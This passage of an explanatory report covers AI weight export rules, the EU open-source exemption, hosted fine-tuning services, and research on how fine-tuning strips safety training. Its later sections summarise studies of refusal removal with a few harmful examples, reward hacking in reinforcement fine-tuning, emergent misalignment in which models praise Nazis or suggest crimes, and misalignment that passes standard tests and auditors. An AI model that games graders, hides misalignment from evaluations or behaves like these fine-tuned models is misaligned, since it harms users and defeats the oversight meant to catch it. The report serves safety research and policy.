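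Hosted fine-tuning of such a model did not export its weights to the customer, as long as the provider kept them on its own servers in the United States. BIS said it was placing no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs, which it saw as a way to share the benefits of advanced models while keeping the weights secure. Under a literal reading of the entry, however, an adapter for a controlled model could itself have been controlled, even though nobody can run it alone. The entry defined parameters as any value learned during training, and an adapter consists of such values. The NTIA's definition is hard to read as covering adapters.

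The exclusion was least clear for gated weights. BIS described closed-weight models in one place as those whose weights "are not published" and in another as those whose weights "have not been made publicly available". These descriptions classify a model differently if anyone can download it but nobody may redistribute it. The law firm WilmerHale advised in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* that many open-weight models would escape the control "depending on the terms of their license". It did not list the terms that would disqualify a model, but the definition in § 734.7 points to limits on redistribution. A developer near the threshold would have had to check its licence before assuming that a public download was enough to qualify for the exclusion.

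These provisions were never tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. That document formally repealed the rule and confirms that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed, though BIS kept a few other parts of the 2025 rule, on chips and their manufacture. The new controls apply to computing power and require a licence for advanced chips that will give Chinese companies, among others, large amounts of remote computing.

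The definition of "published" predates the AI Diffusion Rule and does not depend on it. No entry on the control list now specifically covers the weights of large models, but unpublished software and technology can still be subject to the EAR. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### The EU exemption for free and open-source models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models placed on the EU market, whether through an API or a download. Article 53(1) requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts providers of qualifying open models from the documentation and information duties, but they must still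 adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. An inference API or hosted fine-tuning service can't meet these conditions because the customer never gets the weights. A public download doesn't qualify either if the licence withholds permission to access, use, modify or distribute the model.

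The European Commission explained the conditions in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* of July 2025. A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids people to distribute the model, restricts use once a company passes a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular purposes. The developer may ask for credit and require anyone who distributes the model to do so on the same or comparable terms. It may also include narrow, proportionate and non-discriminatory terms against uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of the Act.

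The Commission says access should be free and open to anyone, but a developer may take reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, if they do not unduly discriminate against people, for instance by country of origin. A sign-up form that checks identities and then admits everyone could therefore be acceptable, while one that shuts out whole countries probably would not be. The Act's introductory recitals also exclude from the exemption components that a developer offers for a price or otherwise makes money from. They count the use of personal data as payment unless it serves only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, so a developer that collected email addresses to sell advertising could lose the exemption even though nobody paid to download the model.

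The same condition can have different effects under the three tests. In the table, "probably" marks an answer inferred from the general wording, not a ruling on model weights.

| Condition on access | "Published" in the EAR | Mass-market encryption | EU open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price | Allowed if anyone can buy | Allowed; retail sale is the usual case | Disqualifies |
| A form that admits everyone | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed for reasonable security checks |
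| A ban on passing copies on | Probably disqualifies | No obstacle | Disqualifies |
| Non-commercial use only | Probably allowed | Not addressed | Disqualifies |
| The user's ability to modify | Irrelevant | Cryptography must be hard to change | Licence must permit changes |

US export law and the EU exemption differ most clearly on a model that anyone may copy and share but nobody may use commercially. The model probably counts as published under US export law, but an EU developer still has to prepare all the documents for it. The results differ because the rules have different purposes. Export controls are meant to keep the file from foreign adversaries, which a ban on commercial use does not do. The EU exemption is meant to reward developers for letting others study a model and build on it, so restricting what others may do with the model works against that purpose.

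The two systems also treat the most powerful models in opposite ways. The EU exemption does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The published model in the example above, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, would exceed that threshold, so its developer would owe the full set of duties, plus those for systemic risk, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, publication would have kept the weights of a model of any size out of the licensing system.

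The Commission proposed a threshold similar to the one in the AI Diffusion Rule for companies that train an existing model further. As a rule of thumb, a company that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties of its own. In the example, a third of 8 × 10^25 is about 2.7 × 10^25, so the company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations would not become a provider and the one that added 3 × 10^25 would. The threshold applies whether the original model was open or closed. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service who trains on a few thousand examples is far below it.

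The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted allowed the Commission to fine providers of these models from 2 August 2026, and gave providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

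## How hosted fine-tuning works and who offers it

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer prepares a file of examples, chooses a model and waits. Most of the steps that matter for access happen on the provider's servers.

### One job from start to finish

The customer starts with a text file in which each line holds one conversation, with a user's request and the reply the model should give. In a sample file from OpenAI, ten users ask about the weather in ten American cities. Each reply is a correctly formatted request to a weather program rather than a sentence, so the model learns when and how to call the program. Customers can write such examples themselves, take them from their records or collect them from a larger model. Training on a larger model's replies teaches a small model to imitate it on a single task.

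Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to the service on its cloud platform Foundry, also describes how to train on only part of a conversation. Its example again uses the sarcastic chatbot Marv. Marv answers "Paris", the user asks for more sarcasm, and Marv gives a sarcastic answer. The customer marks the plain answer 0 and the sarcastic answer 1, so the training uses the plain answer only as context.

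The customer uploads the training file and creates a job by naming the file, a base model and a training method. The provider then checks the file's format and content. Microsoft requires at least ten examples and a file smaller than 512 MB. Content is checked because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the time of GPT-4o, describes an automatic search for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the search finds material above severity thresholds, which customers cannot change, the job fails. The customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the categories. OpenAI also blocks files. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer who considered their data harmless complained that OpenAI had never clearly explained what triggers a block.

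The provider then trains the model. Microsoft does this with LoRA, which trains an adapter. The customer can set the number of passes through the file, the number of examples per step and the size of each adjustment, or accept the defaults. A tiny job recorded in OpenAI's guide made ten passes, processed 1,700 tokens in total and finished about 15 minutes after the customer created it. Larger jobs take hours. Both companies save a checkpoint after each pass and keep the last three, so a customer can return to an earlier one if the model has started to memorise the examples instead of learning the general pattern.

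Before the customer can use the new model, Microsoft's software holds simulated conversations with it and measures how often it produces harmful content. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft stores only the pass or fail result. OpenAI also tests finished models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed the tests even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had since made a change to prevent this.

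A model that passes gets a private name. At OpenAI, the name consists of "ft:", the name of the base model, and some identifying characters. The customer uses it in API requests in place of an ordinary model's name. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes a similar name, which points to a resource in the customer's own cloud project. Microsoft's customers also have to deploy the model, and they pay for hosting by the hour even if nobody uses it. After 15 days without a request, Microsoft deletes the deployment but keeps the model, which the customer can deploy again.

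The customer receives a name for the model, some statistics about the training and perhaps the names of a few checkpoints, but never the base model's weights or the adapter. Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints from one Azure subscription to another, but the copies stay in Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's customers can decide what to use a fine-tuned model for, within OpenAI's policies, and when to delete it, but OpenAI decides whether it runs at all. Peng, Allard and Heidel of OpenAI wrote in the 2024 announcement of fine-tuning for GPT-4o that fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control", which is true only in this limited sense. They also wrote that OpenAI continuously tests fine-tuned models and monitors their use.

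### Model answers and graders

The job described above is supervised fine-tuning, in which every example contains the answer the customer wants. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies a grader, a program that scores the model's outputs. In its April update on fine-tuning, Microsoft (2026) shows the difference with the question "What is the capital of France?" The supervised example includes "Paris" as the model's reply. The reinforcement example ends the conversation at the question and puts "Paris" in a separate field for the grader.

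During reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest grader checks whether the answer is identical to the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital is Paris" gets no points, so the customer has to teach the model the right format or choose a more tolerant grader. A grader can also be a longer program, a service that the customer runs, or another language model with written scoring instructions. Scores have to vary, because if all the answers to a question get the same score, training has no basis for favoring any of them.

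Microsoft recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as choosing the right software tool, applying a company's rules or extracting data from documents. It advises against using the method for style, so Marv's sarcasm would call for supervised fine-tuning. Some Microsoft customers can also use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer.

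Reinforcement fine-tuning is prone to reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores from the grader without doing the task. For example, it may learn to make nonsensical tool calls that match the pattern the grader checks for. Scores then rise while answer quality falls. Microsoft suggests testing the model on varied real inputs that were not in the training data and requiring important intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it.

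A supervised training file shows the provider what the customer wants the model to say, but a file for reinforcement fine-tuning may contain only harmless-looking questions. The provider then also has to examine the grader to know what the model is learning.

### Services that let the customer keep the result

Customers get much more freedom with Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a service for training open-weight models. The customer writes the training program and runs it on their own computer, while Tinker's servers do the heavy computation. The program uses four basic commands, which generate answers from the current model, calculate how the weights should change in response to a batch of data, apply the changes, and save the result. The customer chooses the data, the scoring and the order of the commands, so they can use training methods that Thinking Machines did not anticipate.

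Thinking Machines' Tinker trains LoRA adapters for models such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and customers can download any checkpoint they have saved. Anyone can download the base models too, so a customer can combine the two and run the complete fine-tuned model anywhere. Thinking Machines can close the customer's account, but it can't switch off the copy or see how the customer uses it. An adapter for GPT-4.1 would be useless to a customer, because nobody outside the companies that host GPT-4.1 has its weights.

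Even if a service does not allow downloads, cutting a customer off has less effect when the base model is public. A customer who kept the training data can get the same base model elsewhere and repeat the training. If the base model is closed, the customer has to train a different one and test whether the result behaves as well.

Microsoft is experimenting with arrangements that fall between these cases. It has given the weights of its own model MAI-Thinking-1 to Baseten, a company that trains and runs models for other businesses. Baseten advertises that customers will control their fine-tuned checkpoints and that Microsoft will not see what they build. But Baseten will run the models, so customers who only use them there will still depend on a host, though not on the developer.

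In November 2026, Microsoft also announced plans to license the weights of its MAI models to companies that may run them only in Azure, its cloud (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*). According to Microsoft's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, these licences will at first be available only to companies it works with directly. Whether such a company possesses the model depends on how Microsoft enforces the Azure-only limit. If the company can copy the files out of Azure but has promised not to, Microsoft can't reliably revoke its access. If Azure prevents copying, the arrangement is closer to hosted fine-tuning with more ways to modify the model.

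### What customers can tune in late 2026

Developers rarely let ordinary customers fine-tune their best closed models. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, compared eight developers' practices. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, but customers could fine-tune only the older GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Anthropic let customers fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud. Google was the exception, offering supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time.

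Google did not immediately extend fine-tuning to its Gemini 3 models. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer whose product ran on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June 2026, and that no Gemini 3 model could be tuned yet. In June, another customer asked Google in *Allowlist request* for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because the menu listed only 2.5 models. This customer understood that tuning of the newer model was in a restricted preview. These are customers' reports, and Google may have widened access since.

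Microsoft offered more access to GPT-5 fine-tuning than OpenAI did on its own platform. Microsoft's guide listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview, and at the end of May Microsoft (2026) moved it to "gated" general availability. The service now comes with the usual commitments to business customers, but each customer needs approval. However, GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. OpenAI will shut it down on its own API on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement.

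Amazon Bedrock offers fine-tuning for both closed and open-weight models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's Nova models and Meta's Llama 3.1, but Claude 3 Haiku is still the only Anthropic model. Amazon extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models in February 2026, as AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B alongside Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Google also tunes open-weight models, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning costs more but can give better results.

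The table summarises the main services. The entries for Microsoft, Google and Amazon reflect their offers around the middle of 2026.

| Service | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing active customers | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini; GPT-5 with approval | Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 models; restricted preview for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.1 and others |
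| Amazon Bedrock | Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3.1, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B |
| Tinker | None | Qwen, gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi, Nemotron |

None of the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic is in the table. Hosted fine-tuning therefore mostly lets customers modify closed models that are at least a generation old, or open-weight models they could have modified without the service. This currently limits what a malicious customer could gain, but the limit depends on the providers' choices, and a provider could end it by offering fine-tuning for its newest model.

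### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, according to OpenAI, thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. Two years later, on 7 May 2026, the company told developers that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform.

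Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quoted OpenAI's reasons from its email. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so fewer uses require fine-tuning. That is plausible for a customer who only wants a certain tone or layout, but less convincing for one who wants a small model to replace a large one on a narrow task. Thinking Machines reports that the investment firm Bridgewater fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model to filter financial information. The fine-tuned model was right 84.66 per cent of the time, against 78.2 per cent for GPT-5.5, at about a fourteenth of the running cost. Thinking Machines chose this case to advertise its service, so the case shows that such savings are possible but not that they are common.

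OpenAI is withdrawing the right to train new fine-tuned models in stages. On 7 May, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the right on 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models last until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini on 5 January will be able to use the result for nine days, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. OpenAI announced the shutdown date on 14 October, three months ahead. Its current policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, except where safety or compliance requires less. The company recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement,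 but it is adding no new models to the fine-tuning platform, so customers cannot repeat their training on Luna there.

In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money and computing power spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted. The customer keeps the training examples and can use them with another provider, so not all of it would be wasted. But the changes that training made to GPT-4.1's weights can't be moved to another model, and the customer has no copy of the fine-tuned model.

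The same base model can stay available longer on a different host. In February 2026, Microsoft announced that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would run on Foundry until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 are due to keep running on Foundry for a year after Microsoft stops training new ones. A customer who has downloaded an adapter from Tinker, together with its base model, is not subject to a host's shutdown date.

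## What fine-tuning does to safety training

In October 2023, about two months after OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to its customers, researchers reported that ten training examples were enough to make the model comply with most harmful requests. The training cost less than 20 cents. Other groups soon got similar results with GPT-4. None of these researchers had access to the weights, so keeping a model on the provider's servers does not by itself protect its safety training. Providers have since added checks, and later experiments provide some evidence of how well they work.

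### Why refusals are easy to undo

A model learns most of what it knows from large amounts of text before its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Safety training makes refusals more likely but leaves most of that knowledge in place. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) describe how Jain and colleagues compared fine-tuning to a shallow "wrapper" around a model. On this account, safety training adds a wrapper that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and a customer's later fine-tuning can replace it with one that doesn't.

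In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. When they gave harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta had trained to refuse them, 96.1 per cent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to 2.1 per cent. In ordinary text, people who apologise and say they cannot help rarely go on to help, so the model could continue the refusal without any safety training.

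They also compared the two versions' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the safety-trained version gives token v the probability p(v) and the other version gives it q(v), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), measures how much the predictions differ and is zero if they are identical. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

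The way developers train refusals helps explain this pattern. When people write example refusals, they refuse from the first word and hardly ever write an answer that starts to help and then stops. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own answers, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely continues with anything harmful for them to penalise.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −ln p over the tokens in the customer's example answers, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Suppose safety training has reduced the probability of a compliant first word to one in a thousand. That word adds about 6.9 to the sum, while a later word with a probability of one half adds only 0.7. Fine-tuning therefore changes the probabilities of the opening words most, and most of the effect of safety training is on those words. In the 2024 experiments,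 Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 1.5 per cent of the time before fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The rate rose to 22.4 per cent after two weight updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

### The experiments of 2023

The ten-example result comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each of the model's answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. To test the case of a customer with no bad intentions, they also trained the model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

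*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a stronger model would better resist the removal of its safety training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training. The team fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples at an estimated total cost of under $245. Most of that went on preparing the data, and about $63 went on training. A member of the team then judged the answers to 59 test prompts without knowing which model had written them.

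Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful prompts. OpenAI's filter rejected their openly harmful training files, so their GPT-4 figures in the table come from fine-tuning on harmless data.

| Experiment | Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
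| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 harmless examples | 0.8% | 71.2% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1,000 examples from Alpaca | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Ten harmful examples had already removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals, so using 100 raised its rate of harmful responses only slightly, to 91.8 per cent. The same ten examples raised the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights anyone could download under Meta's licence, from 0.3 to 50 per cent. In this test, the hosted model lost more of its refusals than the downloadable one.

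The effect of harmless data varied much more. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset weakened GPT-3.5's refusals but hardly affected GPT-4's, while a different set of 100 harmless examples removed most of GPT-4's refusals. GPT-3.5's refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than its other refusals, so a customer who checks only one kind of request could miss the problem.

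Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget part of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may work against refusing. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The version trained on its own answers was much less harmful than the version trained on the original ones, although the training procedure was the same. Unfamiliar content or style in the answers seems to cause most of the loss of safety.

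Pelrine and colleagues also reported that as few as 15 harmful examples could remove core safeguards from GPT-4. They mixed those examples into a much larger file of harmless ones, and the model then produced hostile misinformation about one public figure. The experiment did not test whether the model would comply with harmful requests in general. A company that trains on its users' conversations runs a similar risk, since a few malicious or biased users could supply that many examples.

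The percentages in the table are not directly comparable across papers. Pelrine and colleagues worded their test prompts to make an answer more likely, and GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 63.7 per cent of the time even before fine-tuning, compared with 1.8 per cent in Qi and colleagues' test. Results also vary between training runs. When Fraser and colleagues trained the small Llama model on Dolly several times, changing only the random starting conditions, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 per cent. A difference of a few points between two single runs therefore means little, but chance cannot explain a rise from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent.

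Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning away GPT-4's safeguards left its abilities largely intact, which makes the method more useful to an attacker. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 82.0 to 81.3 per cent, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 37 to 35 per cent.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to ordinary requests. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers containing security flaws that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because narrow training had led to harmful conduct across many subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts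 that Betley's team did not see the effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. This suggests that the code itself mattered less than its implication that the assistant was secretly harming its users.

OpenAI's researchers reproduced and extended this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found that wrong advice in any one field made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for providers because subtle errors are harder to find in a training file.

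The same team repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The same could happen in hosted reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the grader.

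Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o when fine-tuning made it misaligned. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed them. On their tests, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

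Most of these experiments used artificial data that was wrong throughout. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from data written by people only when training had left the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A customer whose training file contains ordinary mistakes probably faces less risk than the main experiments suggest.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on two hosted services, fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API and two open-weight Qwen models through Tinker. They also trained each model on secure code to separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

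| Model | Service | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 | Tinker | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | Tinker | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The newer model in each family ended with the lower score. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect later models to be more resistant. The Qwen models also lost some points after training on secure code, so part of their decline came from fine-tuning itself. The scores don't show whether the Qwen models are more fragile in this respect, because the two services used different training methods.

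An average can also hide large differences between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven. They could predict some of the variation from the model's internal activity on the test questions before the harmful training. A provider might use such predictions to choose better test questions, but would still need to anticipate the subjects on which a customer's model could go wrong.

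Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a test can easily miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2 per cent. When the prompts resembled the training data, the rates were 25.0 and 43.3 per cent respectively.

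The team also tried to repair models by training them on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code. The models then looked aligned on the standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when prompts contained cues from the earlier training. Wang and colleagues' repair with 200 examples may therefore have been less complete than their tests suggested. Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the insecure code when the test prompts resembled that data. Harmful behavior was less frequent after several of these treatments, so they may still be worth using, but a good score on a standard test doesn't show that the problem is gone.

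### What providers check

A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) described closed models that customers can fine-tune as "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". How close they are depends partly on how much the provider screens the training file, the finished model and its later use.

OpenAI's early checks on training files were too weak to stop the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. The company's general moderation tool flagged only 21 of 100 harmful answers in their data. GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so OpenAI already had a model that could have filtered better. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, as did Zhan and colleagues. OpenAI then began to filter some harmful prompts, though Zhan and colleagues' training examples still got through when they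 wrote their paper. By December 2023, Pelrine and colleagues found that OpenAI was rejecting those examples too.

Filtering the training file works best when individual examples are openly harmful. It cannot prevent the unintended damage that harmless data sometimes does, because the data contains nothing to reject, which is one reason to test the finished model as well. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own threshold for failed answers, and if the model exceeds any of them, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories were responsible.

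Fraser and colleagues saw signs of such checks in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. According to its log, one job trained for about 42 minutes, after which OpenAI spent 13 minutes evaluating the model against its usage policies before making it available. In the team's test of 440 unsafe instructions, the fine-tuned models were on average less harmful than the original GPT-4o-mini. The small open-weight models they trained on the same data, on their own equipment, became more harmful.

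Outsiders could not tell why GPT-4o-mini improved. OpenAI may have added safety examples during training or filtered the answers later, but a pass-or-fail test alone would not make a model safer than the original. The improvement was also incomplete. The fine-tuned models complied less often on the hate-speech questions, but some of their answers contained threats and insults that the original had not produced. A model can therefore comply less often but give worse answers when it does.

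Partway through the experiment, OpenAI warned the team that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. The likely cause was a set of ten test questions about promoting political beliefs, so the team removed those questions and carried on. The warning is evidence that OpenAI could see how customers used a fine-tuned model and act on what it saw. But it interfered with a safety test that a government institute had commissioned.

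Harmful fine-tuning still got past the screening in later tests. For *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini assembled eight harmful fine-tuned models that had passed OpenAI's existing checks, along with five harmless ones. They then built an automated auditor using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The auditor could read the training file, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and choose further tests based on what it found. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

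With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2 per cent of the harmful jobs at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1 per cent of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a standard set of harmful questions alone caught 19.4 per cent, and reading the training data alone caught 23.1 per cent. The combination helped because the auditor could use the training data to decide what to ask the model. However, each set-up had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, the detection rate with all the tools fell to 6.2 per cent.

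Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden for a large service. Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 20 are malicious. At the rates in the experiment, the auditor would catch about 11 of the 20 but also flag about 100 harmless jobs, which would make up nine out of ten flagged jobs. A provider could have people review the flagged jobs, but blocking them all automatically would anger many legitimate customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer objected that it makes no sense to spend time and money on a data set that OpenAI might reject a month later.

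Some of the auditor's false alarms may have been partly right, because harmless training data can weaken refusals and the auditor sometimes noticed this. Flagging such a job should count as an error if the provider is looking for malicious customers, but not if it is looking for unsafe models. A company that fine-tunes a homework helper for schools would probably want to know that its model had become less safe, even though the company had done nothing wrong.

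### Changing the training itself

A provider can also try to preserve refusals by adding examples of safe refusals to every customer's training file. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones reduced the harmfulness rate after training from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, but adding 1,000 did no better. In each case, the model remained less safe than it had been before fine-tuning.

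Another approach follows from the finding that refusals depend on the first few tokens. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues proposed a training objective that limits changes to the model's predictions for those tokens, which made refusals more durable. They also trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, so that its safety depended less on the first words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged method of safety training suppressed unsafe tokens almost three times as strongly as the standard method between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. This made models better at resisting attacks that bypass the opening words, but it does not show that they would better resist further training.

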